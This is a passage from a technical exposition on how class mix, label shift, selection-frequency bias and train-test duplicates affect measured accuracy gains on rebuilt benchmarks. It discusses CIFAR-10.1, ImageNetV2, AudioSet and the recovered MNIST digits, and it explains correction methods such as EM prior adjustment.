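$$G' - G = \sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)\,\Delta_k + \sum_k \pi'_k\,(\Delta'_k - \Delta_k).$$

*Label shift* is a change in the class mix while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, so the second sum contains only sampling error. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

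### The two versions of CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, has two versions, one with nearly balanced classes and one with exactly balanced classes. In the original test set, each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, traced every original image to the search keyword that had produced it, such as "stealth bomber" or "fire truck". They then collected new images for the 25 most common keywords in each class. Those keywords cover about 95% of CIFAR-10, but the other 5% contains a disproportionate number of ships, so ships make up only 8% of the nearly balanced version.

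The keyword shares that Recht and colleagues published add up to 9.5% for frogs and between 10.0% and 10.8% for each of the other eight classes. The total variation distance from an even mix is about 2.5%. A random draw of 2,021 images from an evenly mixed population would be 2.7% away on average, so this mix is about as uneven as chance would make it.

The bound also applies to a single model's accuracy if we replace the spread of recall changes with the spread of the model's recalls. Even a model that was always right on some classes and always wrong on others could lose at most 2.5 points from this mix. All 34 models that Recht and colleagues tested lost more: the best lost 2.9 points and the others between 4.1 and 15.4. If recall differs by a more realistic 20 points between the easiest and hardest class, the mix explains at most half a point.

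To check the effect, Recht and colleagues built a second version from the top 50 keywords, with exactly 200 images per class. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, offers the nearly balanced version as v4 and the exactly balanced one as v6. According to the catalogue, v4 was the first version on which Recht and colleagues tested any classifier. The 34 models scored an average of 0.3 points higher on v6 than on v4, with changes from −0.1 to +0.8 points.

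Some gains also changed. *Cutout* is a training method that blanks out a square of each training image, and Shake-Shake, Wide ResNet and ResNet are types of network.

| Gain (points) | Original test set | Nearly balanced (v4) | Exactly balanced (v6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network | +0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Adding Cutout to a Wide ResNet | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Using a ResNet with 56 layers instead of 32 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

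The deeper ResNet leads on v4 and trails on v6, but class mix is probably not the reason. For a mix difference of 2.5% to shift a gain by 0.4 points, the recall changes would have to differ between classes by at least 16 points, which is a lot for two networks with almost the same accuracy. The versions also contain different images, and 0.4 points is only eight images out of 2,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class mix. It still suggests that correcting the mix would restore very little of the lost accuracy.

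### How tuning absorbs the mix of a public set

Anyone who can submit predictions to a public leaderboard that reports accuracy can work out the test set's class mix. The accuracy of a submission that labels every example "ship" equals the share of ships, so nine such submissions, each using a different class, are enough to find the whole mix of a ten-class test set.

Other scores reveal the class mix in the same way. In a competition to recognise bird calls, entrants had to list the birds calling in each short stretch of a recording, or write "nocall" if there were none. WILDLABS's *About the Competition* says the organisers used a row-wise F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If they computed it for each stretch and then averaged, an entrant who submitted "nocall" for every stretch would get a score equal to the share of stretches without calls.

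Knowing the mix is enough to raise the score without telling the classes apart any better. Many classifiers output a probability $p(k \mid x)$ for each class, which depends partly on how common the class was in training. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction from a mix $\pi$ to a mix $\pi'$:

$$p'(k \mid x) = \frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\; p(k \mid x)}{\sum_j (\pi'_j/\pi_j)\; p(j \mid x)}.$$

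This is equivalent to adding a fixed offset, $\ln(\pi'_k/\pi_k)$, to the log of each class's probability before choosing the largest. With two classes, it moves the decision threshold.

Suppose a detector's output follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. A threshold of 0 gives 84.1% recall on both classes. If 70% of the public set is class 1, the most accurate threshold is −0.42, which gives 92.3% recall on class 1 and 71.8% on class 2.

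| Mix | Accuracy, threshold 0 (%) | Accuracy, threshold −0.42 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 84.1 | 86.1 | +2.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 84.1 | 84.1 | −0.1 |
| 50 / 50 | 84.1 | 82.0 | −2.1 |

A developer can get this gain without thinking about the class mix, by trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the best public score. The gain carries over in full to a held-out set with the same mix, so a private leaderboard drawn at random from the same data would not show that the gain depends on the mix. On an evenly mixed set, the gain becomes a loss of about the same size.

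The effect is very small when the mix is nearly even. If the public mix were 55/45, the best threshold would add only 0.12 points. Saerens and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a neural network on artificial data with an even mix of two classes and tested it on other mixes. When class 1 made up 10% of the test cases, adjusting the outputs to the true mix raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 40%, the adjustment added only 0.2 points.

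### Scores that depend on how common a class is

Accuracy depends on the mix because it weights the classes by their shares. *Precision*, the fraction of a detector's alarms that are correct, depends on it in a different way. Suppose a sound is present in a share $\pi$ of the clips, and the detector raises an alarm for a fraction $r$ of the clips that contain it and a fraction $f$ of those that don't. Then

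$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If the sound becomes rarer, an unchanged detector gives fewer correct alarms and more false ones. In the table, the old detector has $r$ = 80% and $f$ = 2%, and the new one has $r$ = 90% and $f$ = 3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Clips with the sound | Old precision (%) | New precision (%) | Old F1 (%) | New F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
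| 10% | 81.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| 5% | 67.8 | 61.2 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| 1% | 28.8 | 23.3 | 42.3 | 37.0 |

The new detector has a higher F1 score than the old one when the sound is present in 10% of the clips, but a lower score when it is present in 5%.

*Average precision* (AP) scores a ranking of clips instead of a set of alarms. It averages the precision at the rank of each clip that contains the sound. Suppose two clips out of 22 contain the sound. The old detector ranks one of them first and the other below twelve clips without the sound. Its precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/14 at the second, so its AP is 0.571. The new detector ranks one clip without the sound first, then both clips with it. Its precision at those two clips is 1/2 and 2/3, so its AP is 0.583.

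Duplicating every clip without the sound lowers the old detector's AP to 0.538 and the new one's to 0.417, so the new detector goes from a tiny lead to a large deficit. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random clip with the sound ranks above a random clip without it. It stays at 0.70 for the old detector and 0.95 for the new one, however many copies of each clip without the sound are added.

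### A gain that reversed in audio

*Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* (Moore, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) has the best-documented class shares of the audio cases. It uses AudioSet, a collection of clips about ten seconds long, labeled with 527 sound classes. Music occurs in 48% of the training clips, and toothbrush, the rarest class, occurs in about 46 of 1.7 million. Researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision (AP) values for all classes.

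mAP weights rare and common classes equally, so many developers *balance* the training data by showing the network clips from rare classes more often. In *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019), balancing raised mAP from 0.268 to 0.317.

Moore and colleagues, some of whom had helped create AudioSet, also had labels for 22,573 unpublished clips. AudioSet's creators had found and labelled these clips at the same time as the public ones, using the same procedures. Moore and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without balancing. They scored the networks on the 16,591 public evaluation clips and on an internal set that combined the public and unpublished clips. They also reported $d'$, a measure computed from the AUC.

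| Balancing in training | mAP, public | mAP, internal | $d'$, public | $d'$, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4210 | 0.3297 | 2.797 | 2.797 |
| Partial | 0.4394 | 0.3318 | 2.849 | 2.787 |
| Full | 0.4352 | 0.3249 | 2.828 | 2.768 |

Full balancing raised mAP by 0.0142 on the public set and lowered it by 0.0048 on the internal set. The contrast might well be larger on the unpublished clips alone, since the public clips make up 42% of the internal set.

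Labels are spread much less evenly across classes in the internal set than in the public one. Moore and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes are equally common and approaches 1 when a few classes have nearly all the labels. It was 0.39 for the public set and 0.61 for the internal one.

The difference in class mix could explain why the scores are lower on the internal set. Without balancing, $d'$ was the same on both sets, but mAP was 0.09 lower on the internal set, as we would expect if the network detected the sounds equally well but many of them were rarer there.

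AP's dependence on class frequency can't fully explain the reversed gain, though, because the gain in $d'$ also reversed, from +0.031 to −0.029. Another difference between the sets may have contributed. The creators chose the unpublished clips from those that had been candidates for a label but that raters marked "not present", and such clips may be unusually easy to mistake for that class. Class mix could still affect $d'$, because the clips that lack one sound contain others, and the mix changes which others they contain.

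Moore and colleagues found no significant correlation between how common a class was in training and how much balancing changed its AP, so they have no clear evidence that balancing helped rare classes at the expense of common ones. That pattern would have made the difference in class mix a natural explanation for the difference in gain. They still think the balancing probably interacts with the class frequencies of the evaluation set. They don't report a direct test, which would be to resample the internal set to match the public set's class frequencies and score the networks again.

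The class mix of an audio collection can change without anyone intending it. *FSD50K* (2020) describes a set of clips from the sound-sharing site Freesound. Its creators labelled every sound they could hear in the evaluation clips, which substantially raised the shares of some common sounds. They moved 1,182 clips to the development data to restore the balance, but some very common sounds, such as chatter and male speech, still had more labels in the evaluation set. AudioSet loses clips over time. In the copy that Moore and colleagues used, the most common training class was 18,102 times as frequent as the rarest, compared with 15,009 times in the published list. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for both, so the overall imbalance had barely changed.

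Kahl and Denton (2024) report that the highest-scoring submission in the BirdCLEF 2024 bird-call competition had an AUC of 0.738 on the public leaderboard and 0.690 on the private one. Since AUC doesn't depend directly on class frequency, the drop probably has a cause other than class mix, such as different recordings, sampling error or tuning. Class mix also can't explain any loss in the DCASE 2017 audio challenge, where both sets were class-balanced.

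None of these audio cases isolates the effect of class mix on a gain.

### Removing the effect of the mix

The simplest remedy is to report each model's recall on every class. Under label shift, these recalls should be the same on both sets, apart from sampling error. *Balanced accuracy* is their unweighted average. In the two-class example, the gain in balanced accuracy is +0.5 points for all three mixes.

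More generally, an evaluator can choose any class mix $\pi^*$ and use it to compute $\sum_k \pi^*_k \Delta_k$ on both sets. Precision and AP can be reweighted by counting each example from class $k$ as $\pi^*_k/\pi_k$ examples. This is straightforward if each example has exactly one label. But in AudioSet, giving more weight to a toothbrush clip often also gives more weight to speech or music, so there may be no set of weights that produces the desired mix.

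Reweighting makes the score noisier when it gives a lot of weight to a class with few examples. Suppose a test set of 2,000 has nine classes with 220 examples each and a tenth with only 20, and recall is 90% on all of them. The standard error is 0.67 points for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 points for balanced accuracy. The 20 examples of the tenth class contribute more than half of the variance in balanced accuracy.

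Reweighting also requires the evaluator to choose a class mix. In the two-class example, the new model is 0.5 points better than the old one when the classes are balanced, but 0.2 points worse if 60% of the cases in real use belong to class 2.

### Estimating the new mix without labels

Often the examples from real use have no labels, but it is still possible to estimate their mix. Under label shift, a model's pattern of mistakes within each class stays the same, so the frequencies of its predicted labels reveal the true frequencies. The old model in the two-class example recognises 90% of class 1 and mislabels 20% of class 2 as class 1. If it assigns 48% of the new examples to class 1, and $q$ is the true share of class 1, then

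$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.48,$$

which gives $q = 0.40$. The formula for the gain then predicts −0.20 points on the new data.

With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the *confusion matrix*, the table of how often the model assigns examples of each class to each label. Saerens and colleagues describe this as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues analysed it for modern classifiers and proved that the estimates converge to the true mix under three assumptions:

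- The examples within each class are alike in the old and new data.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the old data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which rules out a model that can't distinguish two of the classes at all.

The estimate works even if the model is inaccurate or outputs incorrect probabilities, but a weak model makes it much noisier. With 1,000 new examples, the share that the old model assigns to class 1 has a standard error of 1.6 points. Solving for $q$ divides this by 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2), which gives 2.3 points. For a model with only 55% recall on each class, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 16 points. Even with the better model, the predicted gain of −0.20 points has a standard error of 0.16 points from this source alone, so its sign is uncertain.

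Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, which uses the model's output probabilities:

1. Start by assuming that the new mix equals the training mix.
2. Adjust the output for every new example to the assumed mix, using the correction formula above.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all the new examples. This gives a new estimate of the mix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

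This is the *EM algorithm*, which increases the likelihood of the new data at each round until it reaches a local maximum. The method requires reasonably accurate probabilities. In the experiment with artificial data, when the true share of class 1 was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods underestimated how far the mix had moved, but EM came closer.

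Neither correction is worth applying if the class mix hasn't changed. Lipton and colleagues warn that correcting anyway could damage the classifier, and they suggest testing for a shift first. Under their assumptions, the mix has changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels have changed, so an evaluator can compare those frequencies in the old and new data. Saerens and colleagues tested for a shift with a likelihood ratio test. With 1,000 test cases, it detected a change in one class's share from 50% to 40% in all ten runs and gave no false alarms in ten runs without a shift.

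### When the examples within a class also change

All of these corrections can mislead when the examples within a class differ between the two sets. Suppose the new set has an even mix, but its class 1 photographs are darker, and the old model's recall on them is 75% instead of 90%. The model then assigns 47.5% of the examples to class 1. An evaluator who assumes label shift would conclude that class 1 makes up 39% of the set, instead of the true 50%, and predict a gain of −0.25 points. The real gain depends on how accurately the new model classifies the dark photographs.

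A change in the kinds of object within a class has the same effect. In CIFAR-10, the most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". If the new test set had contained mostly airliners, aeroplanes could still have made up 10% of it, but the pictures would have looked quite different. Recht and colleagues matched the keywords within each class for this reason.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* extends the correction to such cases by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and estimating their shares from unlabelled data. The method assumes that the sets differ only in those shares. It could work for bombers and airliners, or for a different mix of easy and hard items within a class, but not for a new microphone that alters every recording.

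Without labels, an evaluator can't directly test the assumption that only the class mix changed. As an indirect test, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old examples to match the estimated new mix, then checking whether their features resemble those of the new examples. If they don't, something besides the mix must have changed.

If both sets are labeled, comparing each model's recall on every class is enough to show whether class mix alone explains the change. If recall on a class falls on the new held-out set by more than sampling error can explain, reweighting the classes won't correct the difference, because the examples within that class have changed or tuning had inflated recall on the public set.

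## Image test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

A *rebuilt test set* is a new test set made by repeating the original collection and labelling procedure. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and scored 101 models on them. The models date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the changes in score between the old and new sets are still informative about benchmarks.

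### Collecting the new images

The images in CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images, each 32 pixels square, that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Students were paid to pick out the images that clearly showed one of the ten classes. Recht and colleagues went back to the same collection and matched the keywords behind each class. One of them took the student's role, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for a keyword before choosing new ones, and selected about 9,000 candidates. A second took the researcher's role and rejected images that were unclear or broke the original instructions. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining images at random, in the original keyword proportions, and removed near-copies of anything already in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier until this set, CIFAR-10.1, was complete.

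The rebuilt test set was kept small because the makers of the original might already have taken the easiest pictures. Only one keyword, "alley cat", required searching every remaining image.

Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's set of 50,000 validation images, nearly all of which came from the photo site Flickr. They searched Flickr for photographs from the year after the original collection ended, or from the two years after for some classes, and downloaded 208,145 candidates. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that contained a given class of object, such as an English foxhound. At least ten workers judged each image, and its *selection frequency* is the share of them who selected it for its class.

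The grids also included some original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequency for both sets with the same workers. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If half of a class's original images were in the top bin, so were five of the ten new ones. They reviewed the resulting 10,000 images by hand and replaced unsuitable ones over 33 rounds. This set is the main version of ImageNetV2. The review raised one network's accuracy by about 4 points, so it did not cause the later drop in accuracy.

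### Lower scores, larger gains

Every model scored lower on the new images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 34 | 67 |
| Fall in accuracy (points) | 3 to 15 | 11 to 14 |
| Fitted line (accuracy in %) | new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 | new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 1.63 to 1.76 | 1.07 to 1.19 |

The ImageNet range covers the neural networks. Three older models of another type lost 6 to 11 points.

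The slope is the number of points gained on the new test set for each point gained on the original. On CIFAR-10, the best model led a standard VGG network by 5.4 points on the original set (98.4% against 93.0%) and by 10.6 points on the new one (95.5% against 84.9%). As a share of the VGG network's errors, the lead shrank slightly, with the best model making 77% fewer errors on the original set and 70% fewer on the new one.

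Recht and colleagues consider a slope above 1, with accuracy on the new test set plotted against accuracy on the old one, to be evidence against adaptive overfitting. Researchers developed the models over about a decade, and later teams could learn from more scores on the old test set than earlier ones. If tuning to that set had produced much of the later gains, those gains would be smaller on the new images, and the slope would be below 1. In the extreme case, accuracy on the new set would level off while accuracy on the old one kept rising.

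Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. Tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower all the new scores without changing the slope.

Their cross-validation experiment tests more directly whether tuning to the official test set caused the fall. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts and retrained three networks, each time testing on one part and training on the other four plus the official test images. A VGG network that scored 93.6% on the official test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts. If its settings had suited only the official 10,000 images, it should have done worse on the others. Developers also see results on the training images, so the experiment isn't fully independent of tuning, but it makes tuning an unlikely cause of an 8-point fall. In the 2026 experiment by Fregonara and colleagues,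 a round of tuning on the test set added only about a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10.

Several other explanations also failed. Sampling error on the new sets is only about one point either way. Retuning a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%, and training on half of them gave a similarly small gain. A network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so whatever had changed was hard to detect. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the models in each set and averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones, which suggests that the change affected the models much more than the students.

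### What the line hides about small gains

A line fitted to models whose scores span 15 points is of little use for predicting how two models that differ by 0.3 points will compare on new data. Of the 561 pairs of models in the published CIFAR-10 scores, 59 were within 0.4 points of each other on the original test set, and 19 of those 59 changed order on the new set. Only 6 of the other 502 pairs did.

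The small gains could be real even though a third of the close pairs reversed order on the new images. If two networks disagree on 8% of the 2,000 new images, the standard error of the measured gain is 0.63 points. A true gain of 0.3 points on the original test set, which the slope enlarges to 0.5 on the new one, would still come out negative about one time in five.

ImageNetV2 is five times larger, but some leads on the original validation set still disappeared or reversed on it. The best network led another by 0.4 points on the original set (82.9% against 82.5%), but both scored 72.2% on the new one. Lower in the ranking, a small network found by automated search led an older design called BN-Inception by 0.6 points on the original set and trailed it by 1.2 on the new one. If exactly one of the two was correct on 20% of the images, that deficit is 2.7 standard errors. But it is one of the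 largest reversals among more than 2,000 pairs, and chance alone should produce a few that large among so many.

### How a harder mix produces a straight line

In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues showed how a small change in the population could lower every score, preserve the ranking and put the scores on a straight line. Suppose a test set contains easy and hard images. A model gets a share $e$ of the easy images wrong and a share $\kappa e$ of the hard ones, where $\kappa$ is the same for every model. If the share of hard images is $p$ in the old set and $q$ in the new one, then

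$$\text{error}_{\text{old}} = (1-p)\,e + p\,\kappa e = [1+(\kappa-1)p]\,e, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{new}} = [1+(\kappa-1)q]\,e.$$

Dividing one by the other removes $e$, the only quantity that differs between models:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} = r \cdot \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad r = \frac{1+(\kappa-1)q}{1+(\kappa-1)p}.$$

If every model's error rate on the new set is $r$ times its error rate on the old set, the models' accuracies fall on the line $\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = r\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - (r-1)$, which has slope $r$. The slope is above 1 whenever the new set has more hard images than the old one.

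For example, suppose models err ten times as often on hard images as on easy ones, and the share of hard images rises from 10% in the original test set to 25% in the new one. Then $r = 3.25/1.9 = 1.71$, close to the slope for CIFAR-10. A model with 95% accuracy falls to 91.4% and one with 93% falls to 88.0%, so a 2-point gain on the original set becomes a 3.4-point gain on the new one.

Recht and colleagues offered this model as an illustration, and it doesn't fully fit the data. The model's line always passes through 100% on both test sets, because a classifier with no errors on either group has none on any mix of them. For a classifier with a perfect original score, the fitted lines give 96.3% on CIFAR-10.1 and 90.8% on ImageNetV2. Something else must have lowered the scores too, especially on ImageNetV2.

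The ranking stays the same only because every model has the same $\kappa$. Suppose model A gets 2% of easy images and 20% of hard ones wrong, while model B gets 3% and 12% wrong. If 10% of the images are hard, A has the lower error rate (3.8% against 3.9%). If 25% are hard, B does (5.25% against 6.5%). Models that make similar kinds of mistakes are less likely to swap ranks.

The 2019 paper has a smoother version of the model, in which each image has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A model with skill $s$ classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, which is the chance that a standard normal variable $Z$ satisfies $Z + \tau < s$. Since $Z+\tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$,

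$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

So $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, the *probit* of the accuracy, is a linear function of skill on each test set, and plotting the models' probits on the new set against those on the old set gives a straight line. On ImageNet, this line fits the full range of models better than a line through the raw accuracies. Its slope is $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}\,/\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}$, which equals 1 if the new images vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, even if they are harder on average.

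Converting accuracies to probits weakens the evidence against adaptive overfitting. On that scale, the slope between the worst and best models is about 1.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.93 for ImageNet. Harder images alone would therefore produce roughly the slopes above 1 seen in percentage points, so those slopes don't necessarily reflect an absence of overfitting. The results still rule out the severe case, in which gains on the old test set don't carry over to the new one at all. But the ImageNet slope of 0.93 could mean that the new images vary more in difficulty or that tuning slightly inflated the later models' scores, and the fit does not show which.

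### Three ways to choose images from the same pool

Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates to see how much the labelling step mattered. The first, described above, matched the selection frequencies of the original images. The second contained ten images per class, chosen at random from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. The third contained the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

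| How they chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets had hand-checked labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. That is about as wide as the range among all the neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet, the oldest, and two networks built to match it. On each set, the scores again fell along a straight line when plotted against the original scores.

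These results make the distribution gap a plausible cause of the fall. However, in the same experiment, the matched set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original validation images (0.73 versus 0.71), which should have made it slightly easier.

### Bias from matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the matching step, which introduced the same kind of bias as their example of two piles of coins. Each image received only about ten votes, so its observed selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, the share of all possible workers who would select the image.

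A small invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that 90% of workers would select a clear image and 50% would select an unclear one. Clear images make up 80% of the original test set but only 30% of the new candidates, because the original set had already been through a filter. Now take the images that exactly seven of ten workers selected:

| | Original test set | New candidates |
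|---|---|---|
| Clear images in the whole pool | 80% | 30% |
| Clear images among those with 7 votes | 66% | 17% |
| Average true selection frequency of those with 7 votes | 76% | 57% |

A candidate with seven votes is usually an unclear image that happened to get more votes than expected, while an original image with seven votes is more often a clear one that happened to get fewer. If we match the two sets at every number of votes from 0 to 10, both have an average observed frequency of 82%. But only 69% of the new images are clear, and the new set's true average frequency is 77.7%.

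A hypothetical model that gets 90% of clear images right and 50% of unclear ones falls from 82.0% accuracy on the original set to 77.7% on the new one, although the new set does not look harder from the votes. A second model that gets 92% and 52% right loses the same amount and keeps its 2-point lead. A third that gets 94% and 40% right leads the first by 1.2 points on the original set but trails it by 0.3 on the new one.

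More votes reduce the bias but never remove it completely. In a simplified model with $n$ votes per image, Engstrom and colleagues describe the candidates' true frequencies by a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the original images' by one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. The matched set then has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{original}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{candidates}}.$$

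With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes, the rebuilt test set behaves as though 29% of its images came unfiltered from the candidate pool. With 40 votes, that share falls to 9%.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for each image in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new set was therefore 4.5 points lower, whereas in the first experiment it had been 2 points higher. Both averages are higher than in the first experiment, perhaps because they screened their workers, but the workers judged the two sets side by side without knowing which was which.

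The bias also appears in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched on five votes and used the rest as a check, the five overstated the true average frequency by 2 to 3 points.

### How much of the fall remains

To correct the scores, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what accuracy on the new images would be if their true selection frequencies followed the original distribution. If $s$ is an image's true frequency and $p_1(s)$ its distribution in the original set, the corrected accuracy is

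$$\int_0^1 \Pr(\text{model is right} \mid s,\ \text{new image})\; p_1(s)\, ds.$$

Since nobody can observe $s$, they tried three approximations. The simplest uses the 40-vote frequencies as if they were exact, which leaves some of the same bias. The *jackknife* recomputes the estimate with one vote left out at a time to estimate how the bias depends on the number of votes, then subtracts the estimated bias. The third fits smooth curves for the true frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency, and explicitly accounts for noise in the votes.

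| Correction | Remaining fall (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| 40-vote frequencies, taken as exact | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The exact figure depends on the curves, but Engstrom and colleagues report that it changed little when they varied the number of free parameters. In the three-part split of a change in score, these 8.1 points are part of the distribution gap because the new set contained more unclear images.

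Several things could account for the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Workers' standards may also have changed between the two experiments, and the original images had satisfied workers in both, while the new images had satisfied only those in the second. Other differences between the populations, or adaptive overfitting, could also contribute.

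The correction also lowers the slope, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate at 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after. The ImageNet results therefore no longer show that gains are larger on new data. They suggest that the average gain carries over at about its original size, but the interval also includes slopes as low as 0.92, which would mean losing 8% of each gain.

None of this explains the fall on CIFAR-10.1, because Recht and colleagues didn't match those images on worker votes.

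### The lost MNIST digits

Unlike CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, had unreleased test data: its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and later lost the rest. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the other 50,000 from the handwriting archive from which MNIST was made. They adjusted their image processing until the training digits it produced matched the official ones almost pixel for pixel, then applied it to the lost test digits.

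The two groups come from nearly the same population. But the official 10,000 are not quite a random sample of the 60,000, because half of the 10,000 came from only 48 writers.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 (%) | Error on the recovered 50,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of three networks | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Another single network | 0.86 | 0.97 |
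| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |

Error rates rose for every model, but by less than half a percentage point. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use does degrade a test set, though far less than people feared. Even this conclusion may overstate the effect of reuse. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 original digits, so if those happened to be easy, every model's error rate would have been lower on them. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit by the training digits most similar to it, has almost nothing to tune, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 percentage points.

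The ranking stayed nearly the same. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, as did LeNet-5 and the network listed below it. In each pair, the leader had originally been ahead by 0.04 percentage points, or four of the 10,000 test digits.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to comparing models on the same digits. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. Only the first is wrong on 40 of the digits and only the second on 10, so the second leads by $30/\sqrt{50} = 4.2$ standard errors. This lead stays significant at the 5% level even as one of 4,545 comparisons, if we divide the significance threshold by that number. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the interval for the first classifier's error rate is already 1.5% to 2.5%, too wide to separate it from the second.

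That calculation assumes someone fixed all the comparisons in advance. It also depends on a large lead, because a gain that barely passes the usual threshold would fail if it were one of two comparisons.

### Test images with copies in the training set

A test image that also appears in the training data measures a model's memory instead of its ability to classify new images. Barz and Denzler (*Do we train on test data?*, 2019) searched for such images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. They used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image and inspected the closest pairs by eye. About 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates in the training data, mostly the same photograph with a different crop, scale or colour.

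ResNet-110 got 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images wrong but only 2.9% of those with a copy in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking didn't change on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places.

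The effect on gains is simple if every model recognises the duplicates. When a share $\delta$ of the test set consists of images that both models get right, those images contribute nothing to the gain, so

$$G_{\text{with duplicates}} = (1-\delta)\,G_{\text{without}}.$$

On CIFAR-100, the best network led the worst by 10.77 points before the duplicates were replaced. Dividing that lead by 0.9 gives a predicted lead of 11.97 points after the replacement, and the actual lead was 11.96. Here the duplicates had made the lead look smaller than it was.

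Test images with duplicates in the training set inflate a gain when the new model memorises more than the old one. Suppose 10% of test images have such duplicates, and the new model gets 97% of these right while the old one gets 80%. This difference adds 1.7 points to the gain, and those points would vanish on fresh images. Barz and Denzler found no such case, but all the networks they tested were large enough to memorise the whole training set. They suggest that the benchmark may have discouraged researchers from publishing smaller models that generalise as well but memorise less.

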